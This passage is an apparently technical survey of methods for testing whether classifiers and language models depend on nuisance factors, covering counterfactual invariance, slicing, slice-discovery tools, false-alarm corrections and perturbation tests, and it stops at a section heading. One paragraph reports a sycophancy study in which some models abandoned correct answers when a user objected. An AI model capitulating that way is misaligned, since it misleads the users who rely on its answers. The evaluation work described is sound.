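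*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) uses an artificial grammar in which positive reviews say that food "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing", and negative ones say that it "is disappointing" or "isn't delicious". If all four phrases are equally common, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" alone carries any information about the label, even though changing "is" to "isn't" always reverses the meaning.

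Researchers disagree about how much this gap matters. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that it hardly matters. Demographic parity requires $f(X) \perp Z$, an equal rate of positive predictions in every group. The paper claims that any algorithm that satisfies this condition needs only a trivial modification to be counterfactually fair.

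Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives a counterexample. Put in terms of X-rays, suppose a model scores each image by how dense its shadows are compared with other images from the same scanner:

$$f = \frac{X - \mu_Z}{\sigma_Z},$$

where $\mu_Z$ and $\sigma_Z$ are the mean and standard deviation for scanner $Z$. If densities follow a bell curve on both scanners, the scores have the same distribution on both, so the model satisfies parity. Whether an individual patient would get the same score on both depends on how closely the two scanners' readings of one person correlate. Data with one reading per person contain no information about that correlation. Assigning patients to scanners at random wouldn't help, because each would still have one reading. According to Silva, Rosenblatt and Witter's proof goes wrong by treating a mathematical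 construct as if it were a real cause.

Anthis and Veitch show that invariance is equivalent to the matching condition, but only by assuming "faithfulness", which means that two quantities are independent only when the causal graph makes them so, and never because two effects happen to cancel. In contrast, *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* shows that among causal models with discrete variables that satisfy the independence conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model picked at random from that set would almost certainly not be invariant.

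These results are compatible because one assumes that the cancellations counted by the other don't occur. Which result is the better guide probably depends on how the model came to pass the check. An exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence if the developers never tried to satisfy the condition. But if they trained the model to satisfy it, the training may have produced a cancellation, and Silva describes how easily an analyst can construct one.

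Although the theory doesn't guarantee it, approximately satisfying the correct condition brought the model close to invariance in an experiment by Veitch and colleagues. They attached a meaningless suffix to common words in Amazon reviews, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy", and made the suffix correlate with the review score. They could then produce the exact counterfactual of every review by swapping suffixes. Training with the penalty for the correct condition reduced the flip rate to 1.4%. The other penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, with a large loss of accuracy.

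Exact invariance may be too much to ask. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* proves that if the nuisance factor affects every input variable, then for almost all discrete causal models only constant functions are invariant. A scanner plausibly affects every pixel, so the only perfectly invariant classifier might be one that always gives the same answer. This is a good reason to measure how often answers change instead of requiring that they never do.

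### When invariance carries over to new domains

A hospital that buys a classifier cares about accuracy on its own patients. Veitch and colleagues connect this to invariance with a second theorem. They call two distributions "causally compatible" if both follow the same causal graph, the label is equally common in both, and they differ only in the confounder's distribution or in the rule for selecting examples. They prove that, among invariant models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training distribution also has the lowest average loss on every causally compatible distribution, when the loss is squared error or cross-entropy.

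For anti-causal tasks, Bayes' rule explains why:

$$P(Y \mid X_Z^\perp) = \frac{P(X_Z^\perp \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{\sum_y P(X_Z^\perp \mid Y = y)\,P(Y = y)}.$$

If a new hospital uses a different rule to assign patients to scanners, the effect of pneumonia on the lungs and the overall rate of pneumonia stay the same, so the best prediction of pneumonia from the lungs does too.

The same reasoning covers accuracy, which is

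$$\sum_y P(Y = y)\; P\big(f(X) = y \mid Y = y\big).$$

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for what they call provenance shift, a change in how the label relates to the source of the data. An invariant model's average loss stays constant under such a shift if the label's overall frequency also stays constant.

That proviso is easy to violate. One of their examples concerns a model that detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. For the training data, one site deliberately sampled notes likely to contain such mentions. Later, that site supplies ordinary notes, while the other site doesn't change. Unless the sites' shares of the notes also change, mentions become rarer overall, and the guarantee no longer applies. An invariant model that is right about 90% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones is 80% accurate when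 half the cases are positive. When one in ten is positive, its accuracy falls to $0.1 \times 90 + 0.9 \times 70 = 72\%$, even though it doesn't depend on the nuisance factor.

When the input causes the label, the theorem also requires that the association be purely spurious and, if it comes from confounding, that the confounder's effect add to that of $X_Z^\perp$. Suppose book buyers give long reviews more votes and shoe buyers give them fewer. If the share of book buyers changes from one site to another, so does the relation between length and votes, and the best invariant model from the old site may perform poorly on the new one.

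The theorem also applies only to comparisons between invariant models. Veitch and colleagues show with a small example that a model that isn't invariant can be better everywhere. For example, a faint sign of disease might appear in an image only if the patient is ill and the scanner is sharp enough to capture it. An invariant model can't use this sign, because it depends on the scanner. But a patient who shows it is certainly ill, at any hospital, so a model that uses it would do better. If the association is purely spurious and each value of $Z$ occurs with more than one label, the best invariant model also has the best worst-case performance of any model across all compatible distributions.

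The gains can be small in practice. Anthis and Veitch simulated a dataset in which selection depended on the label. On the biased data, the counterfactually fair predictor was 86.1% accurate and an ordinary predictor was 87.7% accurate. On unbiased data, the fair predictor was 86.6% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one, and did about as well as a model trained on unbiased data.

### A model that copies the nuisance factor

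Take the scanner model again, at a hospital where 90% of ward patients and 10% of emergency patients have pneumonia.

| | Ward scanner | Emergency scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 450 patients, all right | 50 patients, all wrong |
| No pneumonia | 50 patients, all wrong | 450 patients, all right |

Slicing by scanner alone gives 90% accuracy in each group, and so does slicing by diagnosis alone. Slicing by both gives 100% where scanner and diagnosis match and 0% where they don't. This comparison relies on the two mismatched groups of 50, which might be too small to notice in a smaller test set.

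Swapping the scanner changes every answer and reduces accuracy to 10%. On new data, accuracy is 90% at a hospital with the same association between scanner and illness, 50% at one that assigns scanners at random, and 10% at one with the opposite association. Tests at ten hospitals that all send their sickest patients to the same type of scanner will therefore all show high accuracy, even though the model relies on the scanner.

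This happens with real models on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with their labels. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard methods stayed accurate on the domains with associations of +90% and +80%, but did poorly where the association was −90%. More domains help only if the association differs enough between them. Adding a +70% domain didn't close the gap between typical and worst-case accuracy, but adding a −80% domain largely did.

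A tester without access to a suitable hospital could discard patients until scanner and diagnosis are unrelated, which amounts to reweighting the old slices as described earlier. But the balanced dataset may not resemble data from a world without that association. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that balancing training data often fails to remove just the unwanted dependence, and the same caution seems reasonable for test data.

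### An invariant model with unequal slices

Slicing can also raise a false alarm. Suppose a model ignores the scanner completely, and is right about 98% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. Scanner A receives 75% easy cases and scanner B only 25%. The slices then score

$$0.75 \times 98 + 0.25 \times 80 = 93.5\%, \qquad 0.25 \times 98 + 0.75 \times 80 = 84.5\%.$$

The nine-point gap comes entirely from differences between the patients. If every patient were scanned again on the other machine, none of the model's answers would change.

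Slicing by diagnosis as well doesn't remove the gap. If easy and hard cases are mixed in the same proportions among sick and healthy patients, the scores within each diagnosis are still 93.5% and 84.5%. So an invariant model violates $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. The theorem is still correct, but its causal graph doesn't fit this hospital. In the graph, the lungs are related to the scanner only through the diagnosis, but here they are also related through the difficulty of the case. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their paper.

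We should expect a model's performance to differ between slices. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) considered the best possible predictor under several causal structures in which groups differ in various ways. Optimal prediction did not guarantee equal performance across groups under any of these structures.

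They recommend a controlled comparison, in which the tester reweights the whole population to match the group's mix of cases and then compares the two scores. In the example, the model scores 84.5% on the hospital's patients when they are reweighted to 25% easy cases. This is the same as its score on scanner B's patients, so case mix explains the whole gap. The choice of what to control for again depends on the causal structure. If the groups differ only in how common each kind of input is, controlling for the inputs is enough. If they differ only in how common the label is, controlling for the label is enough, provided the model doesn't use group membership as an input. In other structures, neither is enough.

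On American census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that the inputs explained much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted who earned over $50,000, but generally not when they predicted who had public health insurance. A gap that the inputs explain can still be unacceptable. If a model does badly on hard cases because its developers collected too few of them, the controlled comparison will still attribute the gap to case mix.

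The example is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which comparing whole groups gives a different answer from comparing similar members of those groups. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) notes that demographic parity is subject to the same paradox in university admissions. It says that a parity test is a valid test of counterfactual fairness only for causal models without confounding.

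Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, show that differences in case mix can even make the worse model do better on the check. In an X-ray version of their example, a patient has pneumonia whenever their true lung density is above zero. One hospital's scanner adds 1 unit to every reading and another's adds 2, and a second feature of the image shows how much was added. The second hospital's patients have true densities 1 unit lower, so within each diagnosis the raw readings have the same distribution at both hospitals.

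A model that uses the raw readings passes the check and is 100% accurate at both hospitals. At a third hospital, whose scanner adds nothing to the readings, it detects only 25% of sick patients and its accuracy is 62.5%. The ideal model, which subtracts the scanner's contribution, fails the check but is right at all three hospitals.

### What a pass and a fail support

Perturbation tests avoid these problems because each patient serves as their own comparison. Case mix can't explain a changed answer, and one changed answer is enough to refute exact invariance, provided the edit alters only the nuisance factor. Real edits often alter other things too. If no answer changes in 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, the tester can be 95% confident that the true flip rate is below about 0.3%. This bound applies to the two scanners tested and to patients like those in the sample.

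It must also be clear what changing the nuisance factor would mean. Scanning a patient on another machine is easy to define. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant, to have been White. He might have had White parents, or his parents might have had White parents, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Each version gives a different $X(z')$, and so a different test.

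A new-data test directly measures accuracy in a new place, without causal assumptions. Those assumptions are necessary only to explain a fall in accuracy.

In the table, a pass means that the groups score alike, that the answers stay the same or that accuracy holds up.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a fail supports |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing by the nuisance factor | The model is about equally accurate for these groups. It may still depend entirely on the nuisance factor. | The model is less accurate for one group. The cause may be the model or harder cases. |
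| Slicing by the nuisance factor and the label | The results are compatible with invariance but don't establish it. | The model isn't invariant, if examples with the same label are otherwise alike across the slices. |
| Swapping the nuisance factor | The model is close to invariant for the values and kinds of input in the test, if the swap changes nothing else. It may still be inaccurate. | The model isn't invariant, under the same condition. Whether the dependence does harm is a separate matter. |
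| New data with the same association | The model is accurate there. It may still depend entirely on the nuisance factor. | Something other than the association has changed, such as the case mix, the labelling or the frequency of the label. |
| New data with a different association | The model is accurate there, and heavy reliance on the nuisance factor is unlikely if the association changed a lot. | The model is less accurate there. Reliance on the nuisance factor is one possible cause. |

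## Slicing an existing test set

In a slicing test, the tester divides the test examples by one or more attributes and computes the same metric for every slice. The tester then compares two slices, compares one slice with the rest of the data, or looks at the score of the worst slice.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its average log loss over 30,000 people was 0.35, on a scale where a perfect model scores zero and one that gives every person a 50% chance scores 0.69. But the loss was 0.22 for women and 0.41 for men, and it rose from 0.33 for high-school graduates to 0.56 for people with doctorates. Only 400 people had doctorates, so halving their loss would have lowered the average by less than 0.004.

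Slicing can also reveal a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a model to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, using images in which the brightness of the background matched the label 98% of the time. The model was 97.5% accurate on validation data with the same association. When the data was sliced by label and background, accuracy averaged 49.7% across the four groups and was 0% in the worst. The validation set had only two images of each rare combination, but these were enough to reveal the shortcut because the model failed on nearly all such images. On a larger test set with groups of equal size, its accuracy was 51.1%.

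That check left the images unaltered and needed no new labels. All it required in addition was a record of each image's background.

### Searching for slices automatically

Testers often don't know which attributes matter, and there are too many combinations to try by hand. Ten attributes with five values each produce 50 slices that use one attribute, 1,125 that use two and 15,000 that use three.

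Chung and colleagues built a tool called Slice Finder to automate the search. It begins with the single-attribute slices and calculates an effect size for each,

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\psi_S - \psi_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}},$$

where $\psi_S$ and $\psi_{S'}$ are the average losses on the slice and on the rest of the data, and $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_{S'}^2$ are the variances of those losses. A value of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart. If the effect size exceeds a threshold set by the user, the tool tests whether the difference is statistically significant, taking the largest slices first. It reports slices that pass both checks. It divides the others further by adding a second attribute, then a third. It doesn't subdivide a slice it has already reported, because that would only produce smaller and more complicated versions of the same finding.

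To evaluate the search, Chung and colleagues planted bad slices in the data by randomly flipping labels. The search recovered them more accurately than a decision tree, which can't return overlapping slices. Clustering similar examples did much worse. On real data the clusters' average effect size was around zero, so similar examples don't necessarily share a failure.

*SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) made it feasible to search every combination of attributes exactly, even on datasets too large for one computer's memory. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes SliceLine's workflow. The program scores each slice by both its size and its error rate, keeps a list of the worst, and moves on to combinations of two attributes, then three. It saves computation by discarding slices early. For example, if a slice is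 too small, so is every part of it, and the program can skip them all.

Both tools need a table of attributes, which a folder of photographs usually lacks. Researchers therefore turned to embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent its inputs. Domino, from 2022, uses an embedding space shared by images and text. It groups nearby images that the model gets wrong in similar ways, then describes each group with the closest match from a set of candidate phrases, as *CASPER* (2026) explains. Spotlight, from the same period, looks for dense regions of the embedding space where the loss is high, but it doesn't describe them.

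Clusters of embeddings are often hard to interpret because an embedding mixes many properties. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), more recent methods therefore tag each example first, by hand or with a language model, and form slices from the tags. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the user states a criterion in words and a language model is used to select the examples that meet it.

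### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Slice discovery is harder for models that write text, because there is often no single correct answer to score. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this problem by looking for kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another. It represents each word in a text of about 80 million words by 770 numbers, of which 768 describe the word in its context and two are the probabilities that the two models gave it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down each list of numbers into a few of 3,000 learned features, then groups the words. For each feature, the method takes up to 50 words that activate it most strongly, and keeps the feature if the two models' probabilities for those words typically differ by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Another language model describes each group, and the researchers correct or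 discard poor descriptions.

The method found differences that an average hides. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 9.9, against 13.9 for its chat version (lower is better), but the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two. Llama and OLMo models of the same size differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, but comparing them produced the most features of any pairing. The method finds and selects features on the same text, so some of the differences may be partly due to chance. As a separate check, Tjuatja and Neubig had Llama-13B and OLMo-13B write 500 texts each and counted eight strings that the features had linked to one model or the other. Six were significantly more frequent in the expected model's texts.

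Human judgement can help when a pattern of errors is too subtle for clustering. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Perhaps it associates cold places with the north. In the paper's method, a program picks examples that might belong to such a pattern, a person confirms or rejects each one, and the program uses the answers to choose the next.

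They tested this on online comments that people had already sorted into slices, such as comments about women or comments that readers disagreed with. The best strategy was to ask for labels on the comments the program was least certain about. On the "disagree" slice, the program recognised members with 85.8% accuracy after 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Slices about identity were easy to learn from a few hundred labels, probably because their comments share vocabulary, whereas a simpler classifier made little progress on "disagree" and "sad" with fewer than 1,000. These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how common each slice is. If 80% of comments lay outside a slice, a program that always answered "no" would score 80%. The accuracies also measure how well the program recognises a slice that people have defined, not whether a model fails on it.

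A description from an outside language model may also have little to do with why the tested model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness for concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from those concepts. The method takes the examples the model got wrong and measures how much changing each concept would shift the final prediction. It keeps the most influential concepts, clusters the errors by the model's predictions of them, and describes each cluster by the concepts that do most to determine which examples belong to it.

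The table compares it with the two older methods on four datasets with known failure groups. For each known group, the score is the share of the best-matching slice's ten most typical examples that belong to the group. All the methods were run on the same type of concept bottleneck model.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on unusual backgrounds) | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
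| CelebA (faces) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| MetaShift (cats outdoors, dogs indoors) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

On Waterbirds, the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed over water, the group it was expected to fail on. CB-SLICE found a cluster of land birds that the model had wrongly predicted to be medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so size and background together caused the errors.

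Konforti and colleagues think their method does better partly because it clusters only errors. But a cluster of errors has no error rate, so to find out how often the model fails on medium-sized birds over lakes, the tester still has to collect the ones it got right. The method also needs labelled concepts and a concept bottleneck model, so it can't directly explain an ordinary classifier already in use. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that benchmark datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA contain simplified spurious correlations, so methods may do less well on messier failures.

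### How many examples a slice needs

If a model is right about a proportion $p$ of a slice with $n$ examples, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way for 100 examples and 0.8 points for 10,000. The gap between two slices is less certain than either score. With 100 examples in each slice, the gap's margin is about 11 points, so scores of 84% and 76% are compatible with no difference in underlying accuracy.

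Combining attributes quickly makes slices small. Five attributes with four values each divide 10,000 examples into 1,024 groups of about ten. One response is to pool information across groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a regression to estimate each group's performance from its attributes, so the estimate for older women can also use data about older men and younger women. In a comparison covering only two domains, this method and two other standard pooling methods gave substantially more accurate estimates than a separate average for each group. However, if a model fails on one combination but does well on each attribute separately, pooling will pull the estimate for that combination towards normal and may hide the failure.

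Accuracy measured on very small groups can be misleading, as Delzer and Bender show. They built eight training sets of 800 images for four tasks, each with a strong spurious correlation. The rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time scores 100% on a quarter of such samples. On images of breast cancer tissue from two hospitals, one model averaged 75.0% across the four validation groups but 55.3% on the large test set.

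This made it hard to choose between models. Delzer and Bender tried several methods of removing the models' reliance on the nuisance factor, and picked the settings with the best average across the validation groups. For one version of a hair-colour task, the validation score peaked at a setting that wasn't the best on the test set. For the task with squares, three settings of one method tied for first. That method reached 79.6% on the test set with the correct group labels and 86.8% with automatic labels that were almost identical to them. Delzer and Bender think such fluctuations most likely come from choosing settings on two images per rare group.

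### Slices selected because they looked bad

At the 5% significance level, testing 100 slices yields about five false alarms even if the model is equally good on all of them. At that rate, testing Salesforce's sentiment classifier on 172 subpopulations would produce about nine false alarms, and the actual search produced 12 alarms in total. Chung and colleagues calculate that even eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

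The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and is designed to limit the share of false findings among those reported. Of the six significant strings in the *BehaviorBox* check, three pass the Bonferroni correction for eight tests, and all six pass Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%.

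Neither correction suits a search where the number of slices to test isn't known in advance. Slice Finder instead uses "alpha-investing", which treats the permitted error rate as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and each discovery adds some back. Slice Finder uses the budget aggressively at the start because it tests the largest slices first, and these are expected to include many of the real problems.

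Choosing a slice because the model did poorly on it also exaggerates the size of the gap. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate on each of 20 slices with 100 examples. Its measured accuracy on the worst of the 20 will average about 72% or 73% by chance. The tester needs fresh examples from that slice to estimate the model's true accuracy on it.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, turn this into an auditing procedure called JANUS. Before looking at the errors, the auditor fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. The auditor also splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, JANUS calculates the difference in error rate between examples with and without each property. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the examples. A decoy has the same number of "yes"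 examples as the original but no connection with the errors, so it shows how large a difference chance can produce.

With $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))},$$

where $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ are the numbers of real properties and decoys whose difference is at least $\tau$. Suppose there are 40 properties and 100 decoys, and that five properties and one decoy show a difference of 20 points or more. One decoy in 100 suggests 0.4 chance findings among 40 properties, and 0.4 out of five is 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It reports a property only if the difference on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

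Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. They made half of the questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model's error rate was 65% on those and 7.5% on the rest, and JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. On the same samples, SliceLine returned groups with error rates of up to 57% for MuSiQue, where the overall rate was 44%, and up to 93% for LongBench v2, where it was 51%. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, only one property passed the decoy threshold, and the difference for that property shrank from 36 points on the discovery set to 5 on the holdout set.

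The model's errors may still follow patterns that the audit was too small to confirm. In simulations with the same sample sizes (115 or 150 questions), JANUS detected a true difference of 10 points less than 4% of the time. The true difference had to be about 37 points for MuSiQue and 47 for LongBench v2 before JANUS detected it in 80% of simulations.

The decoys brought no advantage. A standard permutation test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10%, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six patterns and also found nothing on the benchmarks. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the LongBench v2 errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS reported one 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the standard test. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to 3.7%. The standard test therefore looks like the better choice when it is available. The holdout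 check is worth keeping with either method, since it cut false reports by more than half in every audit.

### Missing slices and mixed causes

Slicing can't test a condition that is missing from the data, however careful the statistics. A test set without images from a third scanner, for example, can't show how the model handles that scanner. *FailureAtlas* argues that fixed test sets in general cover some conditions thinly and make it hard to isolate the factor behind a failure.

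The tester must also identify which examples belong to the slice. Delzer and Bender tried to recover their groups with a method that clusters images by which pixels influenced the model. In a set of faces with watermarks, the method put 30 images in a rare group that should have had 10, and only 20% of them belonged there. If a model were right about 10% of the true members and 95% of the other images, its accuracy on this group would be 78%, and the failure would look mild. On the tissue images, the method grouped some pictures by a black bar that happened to appear only in healthy samples, and missed the difference in colour between the hospitals.

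Even a slice with clear membership may differ from the rest in several ways at once. Five of the six patterns that JANUS confirmed involve questions with three lookups. For instance, questions that combined three lookups with distracting rows in the tables had an error rate of 62.5%, compared with 27.5% for all other questions. The reported rates imply that among the 80 questions with three lookups, the model got 25 of 40 wrong with distracting rows and 27 of 40 wrong without them, so the distracting rows don't seem to explain the higher error rate.

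This comparison uses joint slicing, which divides the data by both attributes and compares groups that differ in only one. Joint slicing is the simplest way to separate mixed causes, but it works only for recorded attributes, and the groups quickly become small as attributes are added. Dividing the 160 questions by all five basic properties would leave about five in each group.

Matching makes a similar comparison without needing examples in every group. For each example in the slice, the tester finds an example outside the slice with the same values of the other recorded attributes, then compares the model's accuracy on the two sets. The tester excludes examples that have no match, so the result may not describe the whole slice.

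A regression can adjust for difficulty and keep all the examples. In its simplest form,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 h,$$

where $s$ is 1 for examples in the slice and 0 otherwise, and $h$ is a measure of difficulty. The coefficient $\beta_1$ then describes the gap between equally difficult examples. For the invariant model with unequal slices in the previous section, it would be zero. This assumes that $h$ captures difficulty well and that the gap, on this scale, is the same for easy and hard examples.

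The reweighting that Pfohl and colleagues recommend serves the same purpose. It weights each example in proportion to $P(A = a \mid V)$, the probability that an example with characteristics $V$ belongs to slice $a$. Controlling for too many characteristics can defeat the comparison. If $V$ identifies an example's slice almost perfectly, nearly all the weight falls on slice $a$, so the test compares the slice with itself and the gap disappears whatever caused it. Controlling for everything in an X-ray would do this if the scanner's texture were visible in every image. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that comparisons between slices can be invalid if the selection of people into the dataset was biased, unless the tester makes explicit assumptions about that bias.

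Faulty labels can also create a gap between slices without any fault in the model. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer for 90% of examples in two slices, but 10% of the labels in one slice are wrong. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labeling mistakes, it will score 90% on the slice with correct labels and 82% on the other. Chung and colleagues used this effect in their experiments. In their synthetic data, the model classified every example correctly until they flipped half the labels in certain slices. Slice Finder then flagged those slices, although the model hadn't changed. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't remove such a gap. Someone has to relabel a sample from each slice, which gives up one of the main advantages of slicing.

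## Perturbing test inputs and scoring the changes

A perturbation test can supply examples that a slicing test lacks, because the tester makes them by altering existing ones.

### Stating what should happen to the answer

Before running the model, the tester has to decide what the alteration $T$ should do to the answer. There are three usual expectations:

- The answer should stay the same, so $f(T(x)) = f(x)$. A positive film review with a typing error is still positive.
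- The answer should change in a known way, which researchers often call equivariance. If "the hotel has a pool" becomes "the hotel has no pool", the answer to "Is there a pool?" should go from yes to no.
- The answer should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "the food was cold" to a restaurant review shouldn't raise the predicted rating, although it is hard to say how far the rating should fall.

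A model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, so models also need tests in which the answer should change. *MAWILE* (2026) uses both kinds of test on language models that grade other models' answers. On the MT-Bench benchmark, edits that shouldn't matter changed the verdicts of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, about 2.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But Gemma was the least accurate of the three overall and the worst at detecting when an answer had become worse, so its verdicts may be stable partly because it is insensitive to changes in the answers.

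The method comes from software testing. According to *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues introduced "metamorphic testing" in 1998 for programs whose correct output the tester doesn't know. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but $\sin(x)$ and $\sin(\pi - x)$ must be equal, so a program that returns different values has a fault. Researchers later applied the method to self-driving systems by changing the surroundings in ways that shouldn't affect the driving.

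Ribeiro and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2020 with CheckList, which includes invariance tests and directional tests. Contrast sets, from the same year, are small groups of nearly identical examples. Experts create them by slightly editing a test example, usually in a way that changes the correct answer, and a model counts as consistent only if it gets every example in the group right.

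For images, the best-known design is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and noise, at five severities and measures the average error. Its companion, ImageNet-P, uses sequences of gradually changing images and measures how often the prediction changes between consecutive images. HELM, a suite of language model tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, tests invariance with edits such as misspellings and equivariance with contrast sets. It scores each input by the model's worst result across its versions.

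Many researchers still write their own edits, so a "typo" test in one study may differ from a "typo" test in another. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) offers a catalogue of 68 precisely defined edits to make results comparable.

### Accuracy, flips and the worst case

Suppose each of $n$ inputs has $k$ versions, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model is right about version $j$ of input $i$ and 0 otherwise. Besides average accuracy and the flip rate, testers often report a worst case, which can mean two different things:

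$$W_{\text{version}} = \min_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n c_{ij}, \qquad W_{\text{input}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_j c_{ij}.$$

$W_{\text{version}}$ is the accuracy on the single alteration that lowers accuracy most across the whole test set. $W_{\text{input}}$, the score commonly used for adversarial attacks, is stricter because it counts an input as correct only if the model gets every version of it right. If a model is right about each of five versions 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, $W_{\text{version}}$ is about 90% but $W_{\text{input}}$ is $0.9^5$, or 59%.

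With the same accuracies, $W_{\text{input}}$ could be as high as 90%, if all the errors fall on the same inputs, or as low as 50%, if no input has more than one error. The score falls as the tester adds versions, and with ten independent versions it would be 35%. So comparing two models on this score requires the same number of versions for each, and even then a gap may mostly reflect a difference in ordinary accuracy.

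The flip rate counts every changed answer equally, whether the change is an improvement, a loss or a switch from one wrong answer to another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show why the direction of change matters when the alteration is a user's objection to the model's answer. The change may be a correction of a wrong answer or a capitulation on a right one. Of the eleven models they tested, one worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written working.

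Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, since they usually choose each word partly at random. A tester should therefore turn off this randomness or run the original prompt twice and use the flip rate between the two runs as a baseline.

### Scoring matched pairs

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, then answers them again with typing errors added.

| | Right with typing errors | Wrong with typing errors |
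|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 740 | 60 |
| Wrong originally | 30 | 170 |

Accuracy falls by 3 points, from 80% to 77%, but correctness changes in 90 pairs, or 9%.

Pairing makes the estimate of the fall more precise. If $b$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which is about 0.9 percentage points here. With two separate samples of 1,000 questions, it would be about 1.8 points, because one sample might happen to contain harder questions than the other. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 1.9 points with pairing and 3.6 without, so only the paired test can distinguish a fall of 3 points from no change. To match its precision, each separate sample would need nearly four times as many questions.

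The standard significance test for such data is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs that changed:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{30^2}{90} = 10.$$

A value this large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) proposes an extension called Cochran's Q for more than two versions of each question.

If 50 answers changed from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, accuracy wouldn't change and McNemar's statistic would be zero, although correctness would have changed in 10% of pairs. Tran found a similar pattern in real models. When words in science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark were replaced with words people commonly confuse with them, each model's accuracy hardly changed, although around 50 of its answers changed.

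### Typing errors, padding and rankings

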